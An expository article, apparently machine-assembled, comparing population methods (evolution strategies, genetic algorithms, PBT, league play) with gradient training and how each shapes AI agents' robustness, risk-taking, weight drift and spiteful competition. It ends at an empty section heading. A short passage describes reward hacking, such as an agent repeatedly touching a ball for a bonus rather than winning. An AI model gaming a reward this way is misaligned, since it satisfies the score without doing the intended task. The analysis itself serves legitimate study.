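# How population selection and single-agent gradient training shape the dispositions of AI agents

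## What population selection and single-agent gradient training each do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and observes again. Its policy, now usually a neural network, turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase reward. Single-agent gradient training keeps one set of weights and moves it in small steps along an estimated gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Population selection scores several variants and copies the better ones, or counts them more heavily, in the next round.

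Engineers have long asked whether population selection or single-agent gradient training produces higher scores. Whether the two methods produce agents that behave differently is a separate question. Two agents can win a game equally often but differ in how much worse they play when someone disturbs their weights, or in how easily a specialist opponent beats them. A disposition is a stable tendency of this kind, as distinct from the score on the training task.

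### The gradient loop

The plainest gradient method is REINFORCE, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out roughly as follows. The agent plays one episode, sampling each action from the probabilities that its policy assigns. For every step k, the algorithm adds up the reward that came afterwards, counting distant reward for less, and calls the sum the return, Gₖ. It subtracts a baseline b(sₖ), typically an estimate of the return to expect from the situation sₖ. Then it shifts the weights θ:

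θ ← θ + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ · (Gₖ − b(sₖ)) · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here η is the step size, γ discounts later reward, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes the action aₖ more probable in that situation. The update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the baseline and less likely if they turned out worse. The baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. There is only one agent, so all the exploration comes from its random choice of actions.

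Developers commonly train language models with a relative of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often about eight. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so an answer gains probability only if it scores above the group's mean. All the answers come from one set of weights, so the group is not a population of separate agents. Developers also commonly add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, because without it training can overfit to the reward function.

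In a two-player game, the same loop works through self-play. The learner plays against its current policy or an earlier version of it, and treats that opponent as part of the environment.

### Four population methods

Evolution strategies (ES) stay closest to the gradient loop. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, start each round from a single weight vector θ. They draw n vectors of random noise, ε₁ to εₙ, add each one to θ at a fixed scale σ, and let every noisy copy play an episode. If Fᵢ is the total reward of copy i, the update is

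θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

with α as the step size. Salimans and colleagues test noise in mirrored pairs, which makes the rule easy to picture. Suppose the copy with +ε earns 10 and the copy with −ε earns 4. Their contributions to the sum come to (10 − 4)ε, so θ moves towards +ε. They also replace raw rewards with ranks, which stops one freakishly good or bad copy from dominating the step. After the update the algorithm discards every copy.

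So ES has a population for only one round, and only the population's centre carries over to the next. In effect, the method performs gradient ascent on the reward averaged over nearby weights. It differs from a policy gradient method such as REINFORCE mainly in that it randomises the weights rather than the action at each step. A noisy copy therefore keeps the same quirk for a whole episode, and the algorithm evaluates that quirk only by the episode's total reward.

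A genetic algorithm keeps a population of individuals. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Yu, 2021) illustrates this with five-bit strings. Crossover cuts the parents 01001 and 10100 after the second bit and swaps their tails, producing the children 01100 and 10001. Mutation then flips bits at random and might turn 01100 into 01110. The algorithm scores the children and keeps the best n individuals from parents and children together. For a neural network, the string is a list of weights, and mutation usually adds noise to them. The algorithm never averages the individuals or estimates a gradient. A parent that outscores all the children stays in the population unchanged, and a lineage can last as long as it keeps scoring well.

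Population-based training (PBT) puts gradient learners inside a selection loop. In the version that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced, between 10 and 80 reinforcement learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and its own settings, such as the step size. The cycle goes like this:

1. Each member trains by gradient descent for a while, in these experiments between one and ten million steps in the environment.
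2. The algorithm scores it on its last ten episodes.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20%, it takes over the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes.

Selection acts on weights that gradient descent has produced, and random variation comes from changes to the training settings. The score used to choose which members to copy can differ from the objective that gradient descent optimises. For machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues trained each member on the usual differentiable objective but selected members by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent ordinarily cannot optimise directly.

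League play varies an agent's opponents. DeepMind built its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, this way, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a diverse league of continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies. The mechanics are easiest to follow in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which documents the parts of a league rebuilt at Tencent. Main agents are the ones the designers want to produce. They never restart, and they train against every agent in the league, including themselves. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, while league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Both kinds of exploiter return to a starting network, trained to imitate human games, once they use up their allotted steps or win more than 70% of their matches. Frozen copies of all these agents stay in the league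 as future opponents.

How opponents are chosen matters as much as the roles. In Han and colleagues' league, the main agent plays 25% of its matches against itself and 60% against past players, favoring those it still struggles to beat. The other 15% are against main players it has "forgotten" how to beat.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more formal related method that keeps a set of policies for each player. In each generation, it plays the policies against each other to fill in a payoff table and solves the table for an equilibrium mixture. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a best response to the opponents' mixture and adds that response to the set. In Murphy's worked example of rock-paper-scissors, one player starts with only rock and the other with only paper, and by the fifth generation both hold all three moves in equal proportion.

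| Method | What it varies | What it scores | What it copies | Whom the agent meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Actions | Return relative to a baseline | Nothing; one set of weights moves | The task, or itself in self-play |
| ES | Weights, around one centre | Total reward of each noisy copy | Nothing; the centre moves towards good noise | Usually the task alone |
| GA | Weights of separate individuals | Total reward of each individual | The best individuals | Usually the task alone |
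| PBT | Training settings, and weights through separate learning | Recent performance on a chosen measure | Weights and settings of strong members | The task, or other members in a game |
| League play | Opponents and roles | Match results, sometimes with extra rewards | Snapshots, into the pool of opponents | Current agents and past snapshots |

Population methods usually use gradients too. Every agent in a PBT population or in AlphaStar's league learns from gradients. ES never differentiates the network, but it uses noisy copies of the network to estimate a gradient. Of the four methods, only the GA uses no gradient. Since self-play agents also learn from gradients, any difference between their behavior and that of a PBT or league agent must come from something that the population added.

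### What "population" can mean

Researchers use "population" for different arrangements, and a method's label does not show which one it uses. A population may be a set of variants that compete to be copied, as in a genetic algorithm. It may instead be a varied set of opponents or partners that give the learner something to adapt to and are not copied for doing well. The standard StarCraft league is mostly the second kind, because strong main agents do not replace weak ones.

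A training setup can also combine population selection with gradient training. Han and colleagues added exploiters that inherit weights instead of restarting from the imitation network. One type, the evolutionary exploiter, inherits from the past exploiter of its kind with the best record against the main agent. Another, the adaptive evolutionary exploiter, inherits from a predecessor that wins between 20% and 50% of its matches against the main agent, and if several qualify, it uses the one closest to 50%. Under the second rule, exploiters train to win, but one that wins more than 50% of its matches leaves no descendants, so fitness, meaning whatever determines how many copies a variant leaves, differs from the training objective.

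The term "population based training" has two meanings, which makes this distinction harder to see. Jaderberg and colleagues coined it for the copy-and-perturb loop, while Murphy uses it for training against a population of different policies, with PSRO as the example. A reader who sees the claim that population-based training makes agents robust needs to check whether the experiment copied agents according to their scores or only trained them with a wider variety of other agents. These are different causes, and an experiment can include either without the other.

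### Measuring a disposition

Researchers can learn little about an agent's dispositions from its training curve, so they have to disturb the finished agent. They can add noise to its weights and record how much reward it loses. They can also hold the agent fixed, train an opponent against it alone, and measure how much that opponent wins, which is called the agent's exploitability. In small games a computer can work out the best possible opponent exactly, but in a game the size of StarCraft the opponent is itself a trained network, and it may fail only because it is weak.

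Another approach pairs the agent with people or programs that had no part in its training. Han and colleagues, for example, invited four expert human players. Researchers can also change the task, for instance by altering the environment or testing abilities that the agent was never rewarded for.

These tests measure different qualities, and some resemble one method's training much more than another's. ES rewards weights that still do well when noise is added to them, so a test of tolerance to weight noise is similar to an ES agent's own training. Likewise, a test against a new exploiter is similar to a league agent's training. Doing well on such a test is a real result, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to cope with an unfamiliar partner or a changed environment.

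Designers worry most about reward hacking, the disposition to score well on the specified reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a small extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Both training methods can produce reward hacking, because gradient training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward and population selection copies whichever agents score well.

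Population based training (PBT) uses one score to train each model and another to select among them, and a model can improve on either without improving in the way the designer intended. Selecting on the measure the designer cares about can correct for a poor training objective, but it can also cause overfitting to that measure. To avoid reporting an overfitted score, Jaderberg and colleagues selected image generators with one automatic scorer of image quality and reported results with another. A ranking based on ten episodes will also sometimes reward luck, so one of their selection rules copies an agent only if its lead passes a statistical test.

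### What else differs when the method differs

A population-trained agent could turn out harder to exploit, or more cooperative, than a gradient-trained one for several reasons unrelated to selection.

Compute is the most obvious thing to equalize when comparing the two methods. A population-based training (PBT) run with 40 members takes about as long as a single run but uses about forty times the compute, so comparing it with a single gradient learner is unfair. Jaderberg and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between PBT and random search over settings with the same number of workers. For evolution strategies (ES), the comparison also depends on whether "the same budget" means equal data, equal computation or equal hours. Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, a standard gradient method, to match its final performance on most Atari games. But ES cut the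 required computation roughly threefold, because it skips backpropagation and needs no value function (a second network output that predicts future reward).

Compute can also change behaviour under a single method. AlphaStar trained its league on 3,072 TPU cores. Han and colleagues' small-scale copy used 144 GPUs and processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. In several repetitions, the copy's main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole built few types of unit. The copy also played only one of StarCraft II's three races, while AlphaStar played all three. Even so, knowing that an agent was trained in a league isn't enough to predict its disposition.

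The effect of diverse experience is harder to separate from that of selection. League agents meet many styles of play, but this variety need not come from selection. AlphaStar drew on 971,000 recorded human games, and Han and colleagues produced variety by fine-tuning six starting networks on recordings that featured particular units or tactics. A single gradient learner could train against the same opponents. Without that learner as a comparison, an experiment cannot separate the effect of selecting agents from the effect of training against varied opponents.

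Tuning has already overturned some comparisons. Murphy recounts an experiment by Rudolph and colleagues (2025) on small two-player games with hidden information. They suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods had done badly in such games because researchers had kept settings from single-agent work. The bonus for keeping action choices random, for example, is usually between 0 and 0.01 in single-agent work, but these games tend to need between 0.05 and 2. With suitable values, the policy-gradient methods were less exploitable than PSRO and the other specialised methods in the test. ES can also be sensitive to the network's design. Salimans and colleagues found that on some Atari games, noisy copies of a standard network pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, and ES became competitive only after they changed how the network normalises its inputs. PBT adjusts settings during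 training, so when it beats an untuned method, the lack of tuning is part of the reason. Murphy also warns that reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run that a handful of runs can mislead.

The agents being compared also often have different rewards. In Han and colleagues' league, the main agent earns reward for winning and, some of the time, for following the build order and unit choices of a human game. Exploiters that start from the standard imitation network earn reward only for winning. If the main agent plays more like a person than these exploiters do, its reward is a more likely reason than its place in the league. The KL penalty creates the same problem when comparing language models. If a GRPO run includes the penalty and an ES run leaves it out, the two models may drift different distances from their starting point even if gradients and selection would otherwise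 have had the same effect.

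## Theory: how selection and gradients differ on a fixed task

A theoretical comparison can hold compute, tuning, reward and opponents equal, which is seldom possible in experiments. The simplest setting is a fixed task, where an agent's score depends only on its own weights and chance, not on what other agents do. For such tasks, there is a good argument that selection and gradients lead to the same agent.

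### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin et al., 2020) analyzes one of the simplest evolutionary methods. The method starts with a single neural network and a loss U, the quantity that training should reduce (for an agent, reward with the sign flipped). Each round adds a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the algorithm keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔU, the algorithm keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. A larger β makes the algorithm less likely to keep mutations that raise the loss, and with β infinite it rejects all of them.

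This procedure never computes a gradient, but the network ends up following one. Mutations point in all directions equally often. The rule rejects more of those that raise the loss, so the accepted ones lean downhill. In the limit of small mutations, the weights x change as

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∇U(x) + noise

That is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. When β is infinite, the average step no longer grows with the steepness of the slope, as in clipped gradient descent.

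The jitter averages out over many independent runs. Whitelam and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 evolved copies was essentially the same, weight by weight, as the network produced by gradient descent. They conclude that networks trained by the two methods will also generalize in the same way. If that held for every population method, choosing selection over gradient training would make no difference to an agent's dispositions.

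The proof depends on several conditions, however. Mutations must be small enough that the loss changes almost linearly across each one. With larger mutations the search still learns but takes a different path, and with very large ones it stops learning. The loss must also be a deterministic function of the weights, whereas in most reinforcement learning the same weights produce different rewards in different episodes. The proof also covers only a single lineage. The 100 copies never competed, and Whitelam and colleagues exclude methods in which members of a population exchange information. Finally, the equivalence with plain gradient descent holds for an average over runs, while developers deploy a single network. With a finite β, the average of 1,000 runs followed the gradient path, but individual runs looked little like it.

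*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves a similar result for searches that try many small random changes and keep the best. The proof assumes strong selection and mutations so rare that each one spreads through the whole population before the next appears. As the number of changes tried goes to infinity and their size goes to zero, the best change points along the gradient. The result covers simple genetic algorithms (GAs) that only mutate, but not evolution strategies (ES) or GAs with crossover, because both combine parameters from several separately scored networks.

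The assumption of infinitely many tries is demanding. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the share of random directions that lie within a given angle of the gradient. For a network with 100 weights and an angle of 60 degrees, the share is about one in twenty million, and it shrinks rapidly as networks grow. Selection in a real population of large networks therefore chooses among directions that are nearly all close to perpendicular to the gradient.

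Yet ES can fine-tune language models with billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which every noisy copy scores worse than its parent while the parent keeps improving. In such runs, a GA that keeps the best-scoring individual would never replace the parent. ES makes progress because it adds a weighted sum of all the copies' noise to the parent, and that sum raises the score even when no single copy's noise does. At this scale, ES is more like a gradient method than like selection among individuals.

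How closely the ES update matches the gradient depends on the scale of the noise, σ. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that the update converges to the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. The square root appears because a random vector with d entries of typical size σ has a length of about σ√d, so the same σ moves a large network farther from its starting point than a small one. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give a safe noise level for any particular network.

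### Averaging over a cloud of weights

With larger noise, it matters that ES climbs the reward averaged over nearby weights, while a gradient method climbs f(θ), the reward of one network with weights θ. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, stress this difference. The ES objective is

J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

Because σ stays fixed in Salimans and colleagues' version, the cloud of networks around θ cannot shrink to fit a narrow spot.

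A one-weight example shows the consequence. Suppose reward has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one with height 10 and width 0.1, the other with height 8 and width 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise of size s multiplies a peak's height by w/√(w² + s²), where w is its width. With s = 0.01, the heights become about 9.95 and 8.0, so the narrow peak is still higher. With s = 0.5, they become about 1.96 and 7.16, so the broad peak is much higher. The ranking flips at s ≈ 0.076. If each peak has the same width in ten directions instead of one, the factor applies ten times and the ranking flips at a smaller s, about 0.021.

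Lehman and colleagues showed how this affects a search by comparing ES on two-dimensional landscapes with a finite-difference method, which estimates the gradient from tiny changes to each weight. One landscape, the Donut, is a hill with its top flattened to zero reward, which leaves a ring of high reward around a hole. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, much as the finite-difference method did. With σ = 0.04, it stopped further back, which kept the tail of the cloud out of the hole. But with σ = 0.16, it moved the center of the cloud to the middle of the hole, because most noisy copies then landed on the ring. Developers usually keep the network at the center, which here had the lowest reward in the neighborhood.

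In the Narrowing Path, reward rises along a ridge that gets narrower. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway, because further along too many of its perturbed samples would have fallen off the ridge, while the finite-difference method reached the end. An agent trained with this much noise would not learn a skill that needs precisely set weights.

Wide noise can also help. On a landscape with a row of small local peaks before the main one, ES with σ = 0.16 passed over the small peaks, while the finite-difference method got stuck on the first. ES with σ = 0.18 also crossed a gap of zero reward when there was higher reward on the far side, and stayed where it was when there wasn't. With momentum, which keeps a search moving in its recent direction, the finite-difference method crossed the gap too, but it also went over the edge when there was no reward beyond it.

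So theory predicts that agents trained by ES with enough noise will tolerate random changes to their weights, a disposition Lehman and colleagues also found in a simulated walking humanoid. They leave open whether these agents also cope better with a noisy environment or a new opponent.

### Survival of the flattest

Selection that copies whole individuals can also favor broad peaks, without averaging anything. Suppose one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another, but mutation ruins half of the faster program's offspring and only a tenth of the slower one's. The faster program's effective growth is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, against 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the slower program, so the slower program, which is on the broader peak, takes over.

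Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this on self-copying computer programs. From 40 ancestors they derived 40 pairs of populations, giving one member of each pair a mutation rate four times as high. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, raising the rate switched the winner from the faster program to the slower one, which sat on a lower but flatter fitness peak. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. The mutation rate at which the switch happens also depends on population size, according to *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*.

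Neural networks can also evolve tolerance to mutation. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) evolved networks at a high mutation rate and found that, over time, fewer of their new mutations were lethal and more were neutral or only slightly harmful. Nobody rewarded the networks for tolerating mutation. The trait spread because networks that had it left more working descendants, which is a small example of fitness differing from any score the designer wrote down.

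The effect depends on whether the algorithm carries its best individuals over unchanged, a practice called elitism. Lehman and colleagues note that high mutation rates favor robust solutions when an evolutionary algorithm lacks elitism. Many genetic algorithms are elitist. In these, a parent on a narrow peak survives intact even if mutation ruins nearly all its children, which weakens the pressure towards flat regions. A genetic algorithm may therefore produce more fragile agents than ES, even though it more closely resembles natural selection.

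Gradient training may also favor flat regions. It usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and a long-standing hypothesis holds that the resulting noise drives networks out of narrow minima and into flat ones that generalize better. Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence for and against this, and suggest that flatness has more to do with a network detecting the same feature in several redundant ways. If gradient noise favors flat regions, the two methods differ only in degree, and the difference depends on the size and shape of the noise in each.

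### How the selection rule sets attitudes to risk

Suppose policy A always scores 10, and policy B scores 0 or 18 with equal chance, for a mean of 9. A gradient learner choosing between them moves towards A, because it is trained to maximize expected reward.

If we score 100 copies of A and 100 of B on one episode each and keep the top quarter, about 50 copies of B score 18 and fill all or nearly all of the 50 places. The worse policy takes over the population in a single round. Selection depends only on whether a score makes the cutoff, so B's many zeros reduce its share of the survivors no more than scores just below the cutoff would.

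Averaging over more episodes weakens the effect slowly. If the algorithm averages ten episodes, as in Jaderberg and colleagues' work, a copy of B beats A whenever it wins at least six of them, which happens about 38% of the time. B then takes about 38 of the 50 places, still more than the half it started with. With 100 episodes, B takes only about 14 places and A spreads.

ES has the same problem if it uses ranks instead of raw scores, as Salimans and colleagues' version does. When half the B copies rank at the top and half at the bottom, B's average rank equals A's, so the ranks don't favor A. If B scored 18 in 55% of episodes, its mean would be 9.9, still below A's, but its average rank would be higher.

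Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, simulated populations in which only the highest earners reproduced. Cautious individuals received a payoff of 10, while risky ones received 5 or 15 with equal chance. When only the top 10% reproduced, almost all the parents were risk-takers. When the top 75% reproduced, every cautious individual qualified, which gave the cautious type the advantage. At exactly 50%, neither type had an advantage.

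Even so, a strict cutoff does not always favor risk, because the result depends on how often a gamble clears the cutoff. When the top 20% reproduced, most payoff schemes with the same mean and variance led to risk-taking, but Kolodny and Stern found an exception in which the risky payoffs were 8.33 and 25. The high payoff must come up only one time in ten for the mean to stay at 10. In a population split evenly between the two types, risk-takers who receive 25 then make up about 5% of individuals, and cautious ones fill the rest of the top 20%.

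Under a gentler rule, each individual's number of offspring is proportional to its payoff. Kolodny and Stern found that this rule slightly favored caution, which took over in 53% to 56% of runs. They could not detect the advantage once individuals gambled ten times per lifetime.

Over many generations of copying, variation in the number of offspring also slows growth, because growth multiplies. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares two individuals whose lines average two offspring per generation. One has two offspring who each have two, which makes four grandchildren. The other has three offspring who each have one, which makes three.

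A lineage might triple in good rounds and halve in bad ones, with both equally likely and all members having good or bad rounds together. Its mean growth factor is 1.75, but its geometric mean, the constant factor that would produce the same total growth, is √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.22. A rival lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. After ten good rounds and ten bad ones, the first lineage is about 58 times its original size and the rival about 3,300 times. An optimizer rewarded for growth per round would choose the first lineage, because 1.75 is more than 1.5.

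The result reverses if each member's luck is independent. In a large lineage, good and bad draws then average out within every round, so the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.75 per round and is about 73,000 times its original size after 20 rounds. In *The origin of risk aversion*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) derive the general result that selection favors risk aversion when individuals share the same risk and risk neutrality when their risks are independent. A training run creates shared risk if it scores a whole lineage on the same batch of tasks, and independent risk if it scores each copy on its own batch.

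Frank cautions that the slogan "selection maximizes the geometric mean" misleads as often as it helps. When total numbers are limited and fluctuations are small, he shows that type 1 tends to gain share on type 2 if

μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂²

For each type, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the number of copies an individual leaves, q is the type's current share of the population, and ρ is the correlation between its members' results. The formula assumes that the two types' results are unrelated. Variance carries no penalty when members' results are independent (ρ = 0) and very little when the type is rare. A risky variant can thus become established in a population even if it would not dominate for long.

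Risk-seeking can also spread for reasons other than the payoff rule. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) simulates agents that choose between two gambles, with some randomness in their choices. Among 15 strategies, risk neutrality did best when choices were fairly consistent, and risk-seeking did best when they were noisy. But when 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments, the winners were mostly risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu attribute this to better decisions, because the winning strategies tracked the difference in expected value between the gambles more precisely. An observer who saw only the agents' preferences could easily conclude that they value risk itself, when their risk-seeking actually corrects for noise in their choices.

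### Drift in directions that reward does not constrain

All the effects so far concern behavior that influences the score. But a large network also has many directions in weight space along which the training reward hardly changes. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that ES and gradient descent treat these directions differently.

In their version of ES, each update adds α · (1/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ to the weights. Here α is the step size, N the number of noisy copies per round, εᵢ the noise in copy i, and Zᵢ that copy's reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Consider a single weight that has no effect on reward:

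1. Its noise is unrelated to Zᵢ, so each product Zᵢεᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Averaging N of these products and multiplying by α leaves a random step with variance α²/N.
3. The steps of successive rounds are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T rounds.
4. Adding this up over d such weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting point, α²dT/N.

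Under selection, the weights follow a random walk in directions where the reward is flat. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation keeps the walk going even when all the copies score nearly the same, because it magnifies whatever differences remain, including those due to luck. The idealized gradient descent that Hoy and colleagues analyze doesn't drift this way, because the gradient is zero in any flat direction and the weights stay where they started along it.

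With Hoy and colleagues' settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, about four billion weights), 100 rounds should move a typical weight by only about 0.0014, or a total distance of about 87 across all the weights. Drift measured in two language models came within 4% of the formula's rate. The directions that matter for the task contribute very little to the total distance. If there are r of them and r is far smaller than d, the number of weights, ES can learn the task as well as gradient descent even though their weight changes are almost at right angles, with a cosine of order √(r/d).

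The drift matters for untrained behavior because "flat" means flat only for the training reward. A weight that doesn't affect arithmetic problems may matter for following instructions or recalling facts, and the training scores don't measure the damage when that weight changes. Hoy and colleagues picture the original model's general abilities as a broad plateau, where the weights can move randomly for a while without harm before they reach an edge. ES prefers weights that tolerate noise, but this doesn't protect general abilities because ES measures that tolerance only on the trained task.

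The walk has no preferred direction, so it gives no reason to expect ES to instill a particular new trait, such as caution or deceit. Instead, untrained abilities should gradually erode, and runs that reach the same score should differ. According to the formula, doubling the number of copies per round halves the squared drift, and so does halving the number of rounds. Actual GRPO is noisier than the idealized gradient method, and chance differences between sampled answers can also move its weights. But its updates come from gradients on the training prompts, so they don't change a weight that has no influence on the answers to those prompts.

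## Theory: what changes when success depends on the rest of the population

In a game or a market, unlike in a fixed task, an agent's payoff depends on the other agents' choices, so its best choice changes with theirs. Selection and gradient training still often produce the same behavior in these settings, because nearly the same equation describes both.

### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

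The replicator equation is the standard model of selection in games. Picture a very large population with several types of player, where xᵢ is the share of type i. If fᵢ is the average payoff of type i against the current population, and f̄ is the average over everyone, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)

Types that earn more than the population average grow in share, and types that earn less shrink. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, since there is nothing to copy.

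Now let xᵢ be the probability that a single learner plays action i. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a simple learning rule from psychology, with payoffs between 0 and 1. When an action earns payoff u, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction u of the way to 1 and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − u. On average, xᵢ gains xᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) from the rounds in which the learner plays i and loses xᵢxⱼuⱼ to each other action j. The net change, xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the learner's average payoff, is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. They proved that the learner's path converges to a solution of the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit.

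Policy gradients also come close to the replicator equation. A neural policy usually gives each action a number, called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. Plain gradient ascent then changes logit i at the rate xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where xᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ is its expected reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. As *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out, this resembles the replicator equation but doesn't match it, because the replicator equation has the logits changing at rᵢ − r̄, without the extra xᵢ. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, removes the extra factor. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this link to build NeuRD, a learning algorithm for neural networks.

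The extra factor makes plain policy gradients slow to raise the probability of an action that has become rare. If the better of two actions has a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the replicator equation moves about 25 times more slowly, and the plain gradient about 640 times more slowly. This can matter a great deal in a game, because an opponent's change of strategy may make a rare action the best one. But NeuRD's updates are noisier, because a learner that tries one action at a time has to divide a rare action's payoff by its small probability to get an unbiased estimate. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels out in the plain policy gradient but not in NeuRD.

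Selection and learning also share some end points. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and it is strict if any such change would leave that player worse off. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) shows that a broad class of reinforcement learning dynamics, like the replicator equation, eliminates strategies that are always worse than some alternative and has strict Nash equilibria as stable points. Stability doesn't guarantee that a learner reaches the equilibrium. Ianni (2011) notes that the rule Börgers and Sarin studied can fail to learn a strict equilibrium. Every positive payoff strengthens whichever action the learner played, so early luck can make it settle on a poor one. A small population can lose a good type by chance in much the same way.

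### Doing better than others

Both equations subtract an average. In a policy gradient, it is the learner's own average reward, r̄, and subtracting it only reduces noise. In the replicator equation, it is the average fitness, f̄, of everyone competing to leave copies. The replicator equation assumes a population so large that no individual can influence f̄. In a small population an individual can, and it may gain ground by lowering the others' payoffs as well as by raising its own.

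Suppose two firms sell the same good. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 − Q when the firms produce Q units in total. A firm that produces q₁ against a rival's q₂ earns q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. If both produce 30, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium. The price is 40 and each firm earns 900. Two gradient learners that each adjust output in small steps to raise their own profit will settle there.

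Suppose one firm raises its output to 45. The price falls to 25, so that firm earns 675 and its rival earns 450. A gradient learner would reverse the change, because the firm earned 900 before. But a process that copies the higher earner keeps it, since the firm still earns more than its rival. The rival then copies the output of 45, the price falls to 10, and neither firm makes any profit.

Imitation then keeps them there. If one firm cut its output back to 30, its profit would rise from 0 to 450, but the other's would rise to 675, so neither would copy the cut. The difference between their profits is always the price minus 10, multiplied by the difference in output, so the bigger producer earns more whenever the price is above cost. Economists call the end point, where price equals the cost of one more unit, the competitive or Walrasian equilibrium.

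This is the spite effect, which is selection for an act that lowers one's own payoff because it lowers rivals' payoffs more. Vallée and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, trace it to the biologist W. D. Hamilton and to Mark Schaffer, who brought it into economics in the 1980s. Schaffer's condition is that the act must reduce the individual's payoff by less than it reduces the average payoff of the rest of the population. If an animal gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a single rival's by 5, it gains relative to the average rival when it has fewer than five rivals and loses when it has more. In a market, adding rivals doesn't dilute the harm in this way, because a lower price hurts every competitor. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms that imitate the most profitable one, with occasional mistakes, end up at the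 competitive output regardless of how many firms there are.

The spite effect can arise only if the agents competing to be copied also affect each other's payoffs. When a genetic algorithm scores each network alone on a task, no network can lower another's score. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's mean, but one answer normally doesn't affect another's score.

A relative reward has the same effect even without copying. In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) had students in Barcelona run firms in two-firm markets, where each firm's Cournot output was 20 and its competitive output was 30. In one session they paid only the more profitable firm in each period, and every player chose 30 in the last two periods. In the other sessions, players earned money in proportion to their own profits and were reluctant to imitate, even when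 the screen marked the most profitable output with asterisks. A gradient learner rewarded for its lead over its rival would become just as competitive as the students in the session that paid only the more profitable firm.

Longer play can change people's behavior again. In an experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, markets became very competitive within 50 periods but drifted towards collusion over 1,200, as players stopped imitating the most profitable rival.

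### The same genetic algorithm across firms and inside them

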